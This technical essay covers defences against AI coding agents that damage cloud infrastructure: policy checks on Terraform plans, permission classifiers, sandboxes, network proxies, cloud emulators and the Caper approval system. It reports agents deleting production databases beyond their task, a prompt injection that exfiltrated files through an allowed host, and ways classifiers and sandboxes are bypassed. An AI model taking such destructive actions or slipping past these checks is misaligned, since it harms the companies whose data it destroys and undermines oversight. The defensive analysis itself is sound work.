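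Another approach scores a change by its size. Open Policy Agent's tutorial *Terraform* gives points to each action and approves a plan automatically if the total is below 30. Deleting an auto-scaling group (a set of servers that AWS enlarges and shrinks with demand) adds 100 points, and creating one adds 10. Deleting a single server adds 10 points, and creating one adds 1. A plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and is approved automatically, while a plan that creates three groups and one server scores 31 and is not.

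The invented plan above also scores 11, all from replacing the server. The tutorial's policy assigns no points to buckets or databases, so it would approve the plan and the database would be deleted. The tutorial is only a teaching example, but any scoring policy that gives unlisted types no points can fail in the same way. The tutorial's policy is also meant to reject any change to IAM, AWS's permissions system, but it looks for a resource type named exactly `aws_iam`, and the real types have longer names such as `aws_iam_role`. As printed, that condition would apparently never match a real plan.

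Mistakes of this kind are hard to notice because a broken rule often gives the same result as a satisfied one. HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, runs OPA on each plan, and HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* explains that an empty result counts as a pass. The service combines the plan with data about the run, which puts the list of changes at `input.plan.resource_changes`. If a team copied the rule above without changing the path, the rule would find no resources and accept every plan. About a quarter of IaC-Eval's policy scripts needed correction, so teams have good reason to check for such errors by testing each rule on a plan that ought to fail.

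The rule could have caught the deletion of Grigorev's database, because Terraform can produce a plan for a destroy operation in the same format, and the database would have appeared in it with the action "delete". But the agent had working credentials and could run `terraform destroy` directly, without going through OPA. The check protects production only if the agent can't bypass it, so a company can, for example, keep the production credentials on a build server that applies only plans that have passed.

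### What a plan can miss

Some objections to static checks apply less to plans than to files, because a plan is partly a check against the real system. Terraform normally queries the provider first, so a plan can show a reviewer changes that a scan of the source would miss, such as a colleague enlarging a server by hand, along with the proposed reversal. The JSON version lists such changes separately under `resource_drift`.

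However, the comparison covers only the resources listed in the state file. Grigorev's state file was empty, so Terraform had no existing servers to check. With the old file in place, a refresh would have confirmed that all of production existed, and the plan would have accurately listed what Terraform was about to delete, even though he didn't want to delete it.

A policy can catch some of these cases by examining the state as well as the changes. The JSON plan includes the earlier state, so a rule could reject any plan for an established project that starts from an empty state. That rule would have stopped the first mistake before any duplicates existed. Catching the second mistake requires outside information, such as a list of production resource identifiers. Open Policy Agent suggests giving a policy such extra data, including the state file and current data from AWS.

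Some values don't exist until the apply step. In the tutorial's plan, the file for a new server specifies only its disk image and size, and the JSON marks 28 other attributes as unknown, including the server's network, its firewall groups and whether it gets a public address. Suppose a rule rejects a server if `associate_public_ip_address` is true. The value is missing from the planned settings, so the rule doesn't match, and AWS may still give the server a public address because of a default on the network. A stricter rule can also reject servers whose value is unknown, but it will reject many harmless ones. Alternatively, the company can require every file to set the value explicitly.

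A configuration can also call other programs. Terraform has a feature called a provisioner that runs a command after it creates a resource:

```
resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  ami           = "ami-0abc1234"
  instance_type = "t3.small"
  provisioner "local-exec" {
    command = "./finish-setup.sh"
  }
}
```

The list of changes for this file has one entry, the creation of a server. If the script deletes a database, the deletion doesn't appear in that list. The configuration part of the JSON does record the provisioner, so a rule can reject every use of `local-exec` or require a person to read the script. Planning can also have side effects. Terraform's `external` data source can run a local program during the plan step, so an agent that plans code from an untrusted source may already be running someone else's program.

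If an agent creates a server with AWS's command-line tool instead of Terraform, later Terraform plans won't list it. A listed action can also affect things the plan doesn't list. A database deletion is a single entry in the plan, but in Grigorev's case it also removed the automatic snapshots. If another team's nightly job reads from the database, the entry won't show that either.

Finally, a plan can be out of date by the time Terraform applies it. Suppose a reviewer approves the deletion of an empty test database in the morning, and a colleague loads customer records into it at noon. Terraform rejects a saved plan if another Terraform operation has changed the state since the plan was made, but loading records doesn't change the state file, so the approved deletion still goes ahead. Running plain `terraform apply` is worse, because it makes a new plan that nobody has checked. An automated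 process should apply the saved plan soon after it passes the policy check. Just before deleting a database, it could also count the records again.

### Commands

The PocketOS agent deleted the volume with a single curl command, and there was no plan to check. For actions like that, the harness can at least check the text of the command before running it. The simplest method is a list of patterns to allow or forbid. A rule that forbids commands beginning with `terraform destroy` takes almost no time to run and stops the most obvious form of the mistake. It doesn't stop `terraform apply -destroy`, which does the same thing, or a Python script that starts Terraform itself.

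Rules that allow commands tend to grow too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% had allowed every command and another 43% had allowed a whole interpreter, such as Python, though it is unclear whether those are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Allowing Python allows almost anything, because a Python program can run any other command.

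If no rule allows or blocks an action, the harness can ask a person to approve it. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026 it reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that people had stopped reading. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

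The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own systems at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer at work. Even so, the fall during the session suggests that repeated prompts make people less attentive. People treat larger decisions differently. When Claude outlined the work it intended to do, users rejected 39% of the outlines. Some of those rejections were presumably about design rather than danger, but the figure gives some reason to ask for approval of one complete Terraform plan instead of dozens of separate commands.

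In auto mode, a classifier, the second model described in the previous section, makes most of these decisions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the testers' study. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every subscription started in auto mode by November 2026. Sessions that a program starts through `claude -p` or Anthropic's Agent SDK begin in manual mode.

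Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit anything inside the project folder without review, because version control can show and reverse the edits. An agent can therefore remove a database from a Terraform file unchecked. The classifier does review shell commands such as `terraform apply`. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and if it decides to block, it reviews the same material again with written reasoning.

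Adding the second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's tests, the quick first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions from real sessions. With both stages, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary actions, but its miss rate rose to the 17% mentioned earlier. Because that figure comes from only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The trade-off seems reasonable for everyday programming. A team that manages production databases might prefer to use the first stage alone and accept about twenty times as many false alarms.

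Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since users chose their own mode and may have used each one for different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves, which fits the evidence if they review carefully and aren't tired from approving many earlier prompts.

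The classifier's most important limit for infrastructure is that it doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands, including the output of `terraform plan`. Anthropic deliberately removes those results and the agent's explanations, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. This keeps the agent's arguments and an attacker's instructions in a web page from reaching the classifier. In a case like Grigorev's, it would receive a request to remove duplicates and a command to destroy whatever the state file lists, without the list itself. It might well block the command as too broad, but it couldn't identify which resources were duplicates and which were production.

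Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts about the environment. For example, before a git command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives the repository's current status. Anthropic's August account describes nothing similar for a Terraform state file or a cloud account. Even a command that exactly matches the user's request may not be safe to run. In one test in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked for a database migration, and auto mode allowed the command, which also dropped three tables.

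## Isolating the machine on which the code runs

A check on the text of a command works only if it covers the form the command takes. A sandbox limits the running program instead, so the limits hold however the agent words the command. In the story Grigorev repeated, read-only access to the files would have stopped both the usual deletion command and Codex's Python script.

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the confined code shares with the host (the machine that runs it), and the code can attack anything the two share.

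### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

Containers rely on two features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the system, which may have a separate file tree, a list of only the group's own processes, and no network card. Control groups cap the group's processor time, memory and number of processes, so a runaway script can't starve the rest of the machine. But containers share the host's kernel, so code can escape through a kernel bug.

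Code can also escape if the container's settings are too permissive. Some administrators give a container access to the socket (a local connection point) that controls Docker, a common container system. A program in that container can then use Docker to start another container with access to all the host's files. Overly permissive settings seem to be widespread. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges.

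Linux can also restrict a program without giving it a separate view of the system. With seccomp, the kernel runs a short filter on the number and arguments of each system call before carrying it out. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation* describes the filter in Codex, which allows most calls but returns a permission error for those that open or accept network connections. Seccomp is poorly suited to rules about particular files, because a call's arguments contain the memory address of a file name, not the name itself. With Landlock, another kernel feature, a process gives the kernel a list of folders that it may read or write. Neither that process nor any program it starts can then remove the limits. On macOS, Seatbelt enforces a profile of permitted file and network operations. A program under any of these restrictions still runs directly on the host's kernel, so a bug in a permitted call may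 be enough to bypass them.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This second kernel is an ordinary program that handles most Linux system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker would normally have to take over gVisor and then find a further flaw in the host through those remaining calls. The extra layer slows down programs that make many system calls, and some programs need features that gVisor lacks.

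A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware separates its memory from the host's, so code that takes over that kernel still hasn't reached the host. Firecracker, from AWS, creates small virtual machines that start quickly and have only a few simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. Kata Containers puts each Kubernetes pod in a virtual machine, and can use Firecracker to do it. Nucleus' *Agent Sandbox Integration* lists KVM, the Linux kernel's support for hardware virtualisation, as a requirement for Firecracker but not for gVisor.

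| Isolation | What the code shares with the host | What would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The whole kernel | The kernel, or the container's settings |
| seccomp, Landlock or Seatbelt | The kernel, except for the forbidden calls or files | A permitted part of the kernel, or the rules |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel, reached through gVisor | gVisor, and then usually the host's kernel too |
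| Firecracker or Kata | The processor and a few simulated devices | The virtual machine software, the host's support for it, or the processor |

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the company's use of several of these designs: gVisor on its own servers, an operating-system sandbox for Claude Code, and a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work on a user's computer. Anthropic found gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machines dependable, but a network proxy it had written itself failed. This is a vendor's account of its own products, though Anthropic had little reason to invent that failure.

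Stronger isolation also makes the code harder to watch. Corporate security software on the host couldn't inspect programs inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which isn't live monitoring.

### Sandboxes in Codex, Claude Code and Kubernetes

On a developer's machine, Codex by default has no network access and can write only in its workspace, the folder it is working in. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS, while on Linux it combines seccomp with bubblewrap, which starts a command in new namespaces. Where bubblewrap is unavailable, Codex can fall back to Landlock, which Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) calls lighter but less comprehensive. Codex's settings folder inside the workspace stays read-only, so a sandboxed command can't loosen the limits by editing it. The same limits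 apply to any program that a command starts, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. When a task needs more access, Codex asks for approval.

In the hosted version of Codex, a setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured, for instance to install software. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

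Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, shell commands can write only to the working folder and a few other places, and can connect only to approved hosts. Anthropic found that it reduced permission prompts by 84%, which is useful because people quickly tire of them. But the sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and local Model Context Protocol servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) run with the user's full access.

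Anthropic also documents two fallbacks that can let commands run outside the sandbox. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The retry needs approval from the user in manual mode and from the classifier in auto mode. However, an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry without a prompt, so the broad rules that many users write can let a command run outside the sandbox. Users and administrators can turn off both fallbacks.

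Infrastructure tools are especially likely to end up outside the sandbox. Terraform may fail on macOS because Seatbelt interferes with how it verifies the server's identity. The documentation suggests excluding such tools from the sandbox, and warns that an excluded tool runs with the user's full access and its stored credentials. On a Mac set up this way, the sandbox would confine the agent's test runs but not its Terraform commands.

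For agents that run on a cluster, the Kubernetes community is developing Agent Sandbox, which Kubernetes (2026) introduced as a standard way to manage long-running, single-container environments. According to Kubernetes' *Overview*, Agent Sandbox manages pods and leaves the isolation to gVisor, Kata or a similar runtime. *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads* (Kaiser, 2025) presents Kata as the option that adds a virtual machine. The shortest example in the *Overview* doesn't specify a runtime, so the cluster would use its default, which usually runs an ordinary container.

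The project's templates have safer defaults. A Kubernetes pod normally receives a service-account token, a credential for the cluster's own API. For sandboxes created from a template, Agent Sandbox withholds the token unless the template's author requests it, according to Kubernetes' API reference. Someone who creates a sandbox directly has to turn the token off. Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart* includes a stricter template that uses gVisor and blocks all outgoing traffic except DNS queries, which look up internet addresses.

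### Limits on the network

Many sandboxes start with no network access and then allow approved destinations. On Linux, Claude Code puts each sandboxed command in a network namespace with no connection to the outside. The command can reach only a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested host name against a list of approved domains before forwarding traffic. Codex can apply similar rules once a user enables network access.

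By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish one request to an approved host from another. AWS's database service accepts requests to list and delete databases at the same host name. If a developer approves that host so that Terraform can read the current settings, the proxy will also forward deletions.

Most database drivers don't use the proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to an approved host. An agent might therefore be unable to query a database but still able to delete it through the provider's API.

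Anthropic's proxy for Cowork failed because it checked the destination of each request but not what the request would do there. Instructions hidden in a file led the agent to send a user's files to an outsider's account at a service that Cowork had to be able to reach. The proxy allowed this because the service's host was on its list. Anthropic now advises treating each approved domain as permission to use every function available there, and it has changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token. That change blocks requests that use the wrong account, but it wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the agent used a genuine token for the company's own account.

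### Environments that last for one task

An operator can also delete the environment after each task, along with any malicious files or altered settings in it. Agent Sandbox can do this at a set time, and can keep a pool of started sandboxes so that a fresh one is quickly available. A sandbox with no expiry time remains until someone deletes it. When a sandbox does expire, Agent Sandbox by default removes the pod but keeps the sandbox's record and storage volumes, so files on those volumes survive.

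Deleting the environment doesn't undo any API call. If the team doesn't keep Terraform's state file in shared remote storage, deleting the environment also deletes that file, and the next agent starts with an empty one, as the agent did at DataTalks.Club. With remote storage, the environment needs a network route to that storage and a credential for it.

### Confining a process and confining its effects

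The measures described so far confine the process by limiting what the running code can reach on the host and over the network. Confining its effects means limiting the lasting changes it makes, wherever they occur. The two are almost the same for a program that only edits local files, but they differ for infrastructure code, which can make lasting changes outside the host.

Such code needs a credential and a network route to the provider. The provider generally has no information about the sandbox a request came from, so if the credential permits deletion, it will accept a deletion that the user didn't want. A process can therefore delete a remote database without escaping its sandbox.

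Let N be the set of operations that the process can request over the network, and C the set that its credentials authorise. The process can directly affect the provider's systems only through operations in both sets, N ∩ C. A sandbox can reduce N by blocking hosts and C by hiding credentials, but both sets must still contain every operation in T, the set that the task requires, or the agent can't do its job.

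At PocketOS, the deletion was in N ∩ C but not in T. Narrower credentials, covered in the section on checks at the cloud interface, could block that kind of deletion. The DataTalks.Club case was harder because the task called for deletions. Removing the duplicates and removing the originals required the same kinds of operation on different resources, so a limit on operations alone couldn't have allowed one and blocked the other.

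Google Cloud describes Agent Sandbox as a boundary that reduces the risk of vulnerabilities leading to data loss or damage to production systems. The claim is reasonable for code that tries to break out and attack other programs on the same machine or steal their credentials. It doesn't cover requests that the sandbox permits and the provider accepts, and neither of the two deletions involved a breakout.

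### Three configurations compared

Suppose a developer asks an agent to enlarge a web server, and the agent mistakenly runs `terraform destroy`. The state file lists the production database, deletion protection is off, and the sandbox has no flaws.

With no network, the command fails because Terraform can't reach AWS. The agent can still edit the configuration and run `terraform validate` if the provider's plug-in is already installed, but a normal plan also fails. This setup suits an agent that writes code for another system to apply. The database's safety then depends on that system, because the agent can remove the database's block from the file and a build server may later carry out the deletion. The network limit also has to cover every tool the agent has. If a local Model Context Protocol server holds AWS credentials and runs outside the sandbox, the agent can use it to delete the database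 even though its own shell has no network access.

With network access but no credentials, Terraform can download its plug-in, but AWS rejects its requests to read or delete resources. The database is safe as long as the agent can't obtain a credential on its own. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials, unless the user blocks access. Programs on a rented server can often get a temporary credential from the provider's metadata service, at an address reachable only from that machine. Claude Code's proxy normally refuses host names that lead to that address, but a sandbox without such a rule may let the agent reach the service.

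In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included a step to send the machine's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. The request came from the user, so checks on the user's intent had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the theft, such as hiding the credentials folder and blocking the outgoing connection. Confining the process is therefore the right defence against this kind of theft. It might also have helped at PocketOS if the file containing the token had been outside the folders the agent needed.

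The command succeeds if Terraform has both network access and a production credential, whether it runs in a container, under gVisor or in a Firecracker virtual machine. The sandbox permits everything that Terraform does locally, and AWS deletes the database. The operator can then destroy the virtual machine without leaving a trace on the host, but this does not restore the database.

Some products keep the credential out of the sandbox but still let the code use it. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder in place of a real key, and its proxy substitutes the key in requests to approved hosts. AWS requests carry a signature calculated with the key, so the proxy has to sign them again. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly recommends a credential broker outside the environment that adds secrets to approved requests. This is good protection against theft because the code never holds the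 real credential. But the provider still receives a properly authenticated request, so unless the proxy or broker also restricts which operations are allowed, `terraform destroy` works just as it would with the real key in the sandbox.

### Testing a sandbox from the inside

All of this assumes that the sandbox works as its operator thinks it does. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had reached real systems from test environments thought to be isolated. Reading the configuration isn't enough to rule that out, so it makes sense to run code inside the sandbox and see what it can reach.

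Rabin and colleagues wrote SandboxEval for this purpose. It has 51 Python tests: 19 look for information about the system and its files, 17 concern changes to files and permissions, eight attempt outside communication, and seven cover dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting down the machine. The suite is meant for testing environments researchers use to run and score model-written code.

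Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems, runs untrusted code in a Kubernetes pod with gVisor, an ordinary user account, resource limits and read-only copies of the data. Its network policy blocks all traffic except to a few addresses that the cluster needs. In tests, code in the pod couldn't contact a website, look up an address through an outside DNS server, or connect to a remote machine. It also couldn't transfer data to Google Cloud or Amazon storage, even when given credentials.

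On a research laptop, all the communication tests succeeded, and so did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine. The comparison doesn't show how much gVisor contributed, because Dyff had several protections at once. The network policy probably accounts for most of the difference in communication, and such a policy can also work with ordinary containers.

The tests also found that Dyff's environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts, exposed keys and internal addresses to the untrusted code. The paper doesn't say what the keys could unlock, but the finding prompted a review. Such exposure does little harm while the network is closed, but if someone later opened the network for a Terraform job, code in the sandbox might be able to use those keys.

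To avoid damage, the researchers often checked whether an action was permitted instead of performing it, for example by testing whether a file was writable. They tested only one installation of one platform, and none of the 51 tests was an attempt to exploit a bug in gVisor or the kernel. A good result is therefore better evidence of secure settings than of strong underlying isolation.

For infrastructure, the suite would also need to test what a credential can do. Its cloud test uploads and downloads files. Passing it shows that the code can reach cloud storage, but not whether the same credential could delete a database. A more useful test would use the agent's own credential to attempt a forbidden deletion on a disposable resource, and confirm that the provider refuses it.

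## Trial runs on emulated clouds and snapshots

A trial run executes code away from the live system so that a person or program can judge its effects before accepting them. Code that changes a provider's resources can run against an emulated cloud or in a spare account, and code that changes local files can run on a copy of the machine that the operator later keeps or discards.

### Emulated clouds

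An emulated cloud is local software that responds to cloud API calls as a provider would, without creating real resources. When Terraform sends LocalStack, a popular AWS emulator, a request to start a server, LocalStack records the server's name, state and location and returns an identifier, but no machine starts. The developer only has to change the address Terraform sends its requests to. According to LocalStack, new releases since March 2026 have required an account and an access token, even for automated tests.

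Nekrasov's team replaced AWS with LocalStack when they corrected the IaC-Eval benchmark. The original benchmark sent requests to a real AWS account, which they say carried a constant risk of creating resources by accident. Test runs could also interfere with each other, and AWS's rate limits slowed them down.

An emulator can reveal effects that a static check misses. For example, a Python script might delete a database through AWS's official library. If the script runs against an emulator that contains a matching database, the database disappears from the emulator's records and a program can report the deletion.

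The emulator has to contain that database first, and a fresh emulator is empty. If Grigorev had tried `terraform destroy` on an empty LocalStack, Terraform would have looked for each resource listed in the old state file, found none of them, and normally reported nothing to delete. A command that later deleted production would have looked harmless in the trial. To prevent this, an operator would have to fill the emulator with resources that match the real ones, including their identifiers. Even then, the emulator would lack the real data, so it couldn't show that a table held two and a half years of homework.

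### Where emulators and providers differ

In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues sent the same sequences of calls to emulators and to the real services, then compared the responses and the resulting state. They tested LocalStack and Azurite, Microsoft's emulator of Azure storage, on five storage and database services. Of 255 API operations, 94 (37%) could behave differently from the real services. The emulators' developers had listed 37 of those 94 as fully supported.

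The team also ran the test suites of ten open-source projects on both the emulator and the real cloud, and the results differed for five projects. In 96 of the 100 tests that differed, the code passed on the emulator and failed on the real cloud. One project supplied 79 of them, so the proportion may not be typical, but a false pass is the worrying kind of error for anybody who treats a successful trial as permission to proceed.

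Several of the differences bear directly on infrastructure:

- **Permissions.** The emulators often accepted requests that the provider refuses for lack of authorisation. LocalStack's *Security Testing* describes a feature that enforces AWS permission policies locally, which should narrow this gap for teams that use it. The real AWS also needs time to spread a permission change through its systems, so a script that creates a role and uses it at once may work locally and fail in AWS.
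- **Timing.** Azure deletes a storage container in the background, while Azurite deletes it before answering. A script that deletes a container and immediately recreates it under the same name works in Azurite, but Azure refuses because the deletion is still under way.
- **Recovery.** When asked to restore a deleted container, Azure brings back the contents. Azurite gives the same answer but creates an empty container. A team that checked only the answer would believe that it had rehearsed its recovery.
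- **Dependencies.** Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators*, describe a known fault in LocalStack, which lets a caller delete a private network that still has an internet gateway. AWS refuses. A cleanup script could therefore succeed in the trial and stop halfway on the real account.
- **Quotas.** A provider limits, for example, how many processors a customer may rent in a region. An emulator that only keeps records has no shortage of processors. It can run short of other things, and one project's stress test used up LocalStack's network connections although the same test passed on the real cloud.

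Emulator developers keep closing such gaps. By the time of publication, they had fixed five of the ten bugs that Mazhar's team reported. The percentages will therefore go out of date sooner than the kinds of difference. In August, LocalStack (2026) was still adding support for in-place updates to more resource types in CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code tool. A database can lose its data if an edit replaces it instead of updating it in place, as with the encryption setting described earlier.

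### Emulators that a model writes from documentation

AWS has more than 240 services, and developers have had to write the emulation for each one by hand. According to Bhatnagar and colleagues, the most advanced emulator partially covered 95 of them in 2025. LocalStack (2026) now reports more than 100 in its full set. Moto, the library behind much of LocalStack, handled 236 of the 731 operations that Bhatnagar's team counted across four services, and only 5 of 45 for AWS's network firewall.

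Their proposal is to have a language model read the provider's documentation and write the emulator. The model doesn't write ordinary code. It describes each resource as a state machine, which consists of the conditions the resource can be in and the operations that move it from one to another. The language for these descriptions has only four basic steps: read a value, write a value, assert that something is true, and call an operation on another resource. In simplified form, the rule for deleting a public internet address might be:

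```
DestroyPublicIP():
    assert(no network interface is attached)
    write(status, idle)
```

If an interface is still attached, the assertion fails and the emulator returns an error, as the cloud would. A hand-written program executes these rules. Because the language is narrow, other programs can check the rules for obvious faults, such as an operation that should only describe a resource but also changes it. The team also wants to generate calls that exercise every rule, send them to both the emulator and the real cloud, and have the model correct any differences.

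They tested a prototype without that last step, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prototype gave the same responses as AWS on 11 of 12 sequences of calls, compared with 3 for an emulator that the same model wrote directly as code. For instance, when asked to start a server that was already running, the directly written emulator reported success, whereas AWS returns an error.

Twelve sequences are too few to estimate accuracy. The prototype has a rule for each of the 45 firewall operations, but some of the rules may be wrong. Documentation also omits many details, and for those the method relies on comparing the emulator with the real cloud, which can't be done for every possible program. Broad coverage is still valuable for trial runs of agents, even with some errors, because agents can't try an operation that the emulator lacks.

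### Test accounts and dry runs

A separate test account avoids most of the problems of imitating a cloud, because the real provider handles the calls. Permission changes take as long as usual to take effect, and AWS refuses to delete a network that is still in use. The resources cost money, but testing storage calls can be cheap. Mazhar's team ran 189 tests from one project 500 times against Azure, with more than 120,000 calls in each run, for $74.50 in total.

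The test account lacks production's data, its traffic and the other people changing it. AWS applies many quotas to each account separately, so a deployment can succeed in a nearly empty test account and fail in a full one. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent deleting part of a network while another is creating a server in it. Each change may pass its own trial and still conflict with the other in production. The test account also has to be fully separate from production. At PocketOS, one token was valid for both staging and production.

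A dry run puts the question to the real system. Many operations of EC2, AWS's server-rental service, accept a `DryRun` option, with which AWS reports whether the caller has permission and does nothing else. Kubernetes goes further:

```
kubectl delete namespace shop --dry-run=server
```

The cluster runs this request through its permission check, validation and policies, then stops just before saving the change. The response confirms that the cluster would delete `shop`, but it doesn't list the applications and data inside. A dry run also requires the same permission as the real operation, so an agent that can do a dry run of a deletion can perform the deletion by leaving out the dry-run option.

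| Trial | What it reproduces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated cloud | The provider's answers and simple changes of state | Real data, quotas and delays, and some permission checks and dependencies |
| Test account | The provider's real behaviour | Production's data, quotas and other users |
| EC2 dry run | The permission decision in the real account | The effects of the call |
| Kubernetes server-side dry run | Permission, validation and cluster policies | What the cluster does after it saves the change |

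Many operations have no dry run, including the AWS API call that deletes a relational database. For those, `terraform plan` is often the closest substitute, though it has the gaps described earlier.

### Snapshots that depend on an exit code

On a local machine, software can copy the real files, so the operator doesn't need an emulator. The system takes a snapshot, which records the state of the files at one moment, then runs the command and evaluates the result. It either keeps the result (a commit) or restores the files from the snapshot (a rollback). The usefulness of this method depends mostly on how the system evaluates the result.

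Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, describes a prototype with a very simple judge. It sorts commands into three groups with fixed rules. Commands known to be safe run directly, commands known to be destructive never run, and everything else runs after a snapshot. For that last group, let S be the condition of the files before command C, and Δ the change that C makes. Afterwards the condition is

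- S + Δ if C succeeds,
- S if C fails.

Success here means the program returned exit code 0, which conventionally indicates that it finished without an error.

Suppose an agent runs `python3 cleanup.py`, a script that deletes the project's source folder. The command is on neither list, so the sandbox takes a snapshot. The script deletes the folder and returns 0. The sandbox counts this as success, keeps the deletion and discards the snapshot, which was the only way to restore the folder. The sandbox can also undo harmless commands. A test suite usually returns a nonzero code when a test fails, so the sandbox would undo the run and remove any log files the agent needed to find the fault.

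Yan reports a 100% success rate in each of four groups of 20 attempts: read-only commands, commands on the forbidden list, failures and valid changes. No group tested harmful commands that exit normally. The method is useful against half-finished installations, but an exit code doesn't show whether anyone wanted the result. The delay is also larger than the paper's summary suggests. Copying a 250 MB project added 1.82 seconds to a 4.69-second installation, which is 39%, but the paper gives 14.5%.

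### Caper: judging a command by its effects

Caper, a system published in October 2026, also runs the command first, but a language model judges what the command did. The paper that presents it, *Shall We Approve?*, opens with a user who asks an agent to remove the build artifacts (files that a program can regenerate from the source code) and compile the project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The program `make` looks up what "clean" means in a file called the Makefile, and the paper imagines two workspaces in which that file differs. Simplified, the two versions are:

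```
# Workspace A
clean:
	rm -rf src .git

# Workspace B
clean:
	rm -rf build
```

The command deletes the source code and its recorded history in workspace A, but only files that the next step recreates in workspace B. The request and the command are identical in both, so a classifier that receives only those two texts can't tell the cases apart. It could read the Makefile, but the Makefile might call a script, which might call another script or a compiled program.

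Caper handles the command in these steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working. The container has no network access.
2. It runs the command under `strace`, a Linux tool that records the system calls of a program and of every program it starts. It holds back the output.
3. It compares the files before and after, and combines the differences with the recorded calls into a short report.
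4. A second language model, the approver, reads the report and decides.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper discards the snapshot and passes the output to the agent. The command has then run exactly once. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Most system calls in a raw record are routine, such as those a program makes to load its libraries, so Caper's report leaves them out. It keeps lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to a network, and output that a user would receive. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. If a process read a file before it wrote output or tried to send data, the report lists that file as a possible source. It also lists any successful read of a password file or private key, even if nothing else happened, but never copies the secret.

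Caper aims to keep each report under 4 KB and never lets one exceed 8 KB. When a report would be too large, Caper groups files by folder and then gives only counts, and it notes how much it left out. The median report on the main benchmark was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record.

In one recorded case, an agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and whose name suggests it checks dependencies. The report showed that the script had read credentials from the `.env` file, produced 165 bytes of output, and tried and failed to connect to three addresses. It listed no lasting changes to files. The approver blocked the command because a dependency check doesn't need to read credentials and contact outside machines.

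The approver also receives the user's task, the earlier conversation and the command. It is instructed to treat all of this as evidence and never to follow instructions that appear inside it, since an attacker may have written some of the text. It is also warned that a command isn't necessarily safe just because no network connection was recorded.

### How Caper performed

The paper tests Caper, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, on the 682 tasks in the SABER benchmark that need only a shell. In each task, the agent works on an ordinary programming request that could lead to a particular harm, such as deleting data or leaking a password. In some tasks an attacker has planted instructions, in others the agent is likely to make a mistake, and in the rest the user asks for something that the state of the project makes dangerous.

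The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, tests hidden harm directly. The Caper team built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The harmful code is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a false alarm.

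| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on hidden-harm tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Range of all six existing systems | 14.8–21.2% | 35.3–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison took place inside Claude Code, where the team replaced the built-in permission classifier with Caper and changed nothing else. On the hidden-harm tasks, the harm rate dropped to 6.9%, compared with 62.7% for the built-in classifier. The drop on SABER was smaller, to 10.0% from 14.8%. Both approvers used the same OpenAI model, so the difference comes from the method, but the figures for auto mode don't measure how the classifier performs with the models Anthropic supplies.

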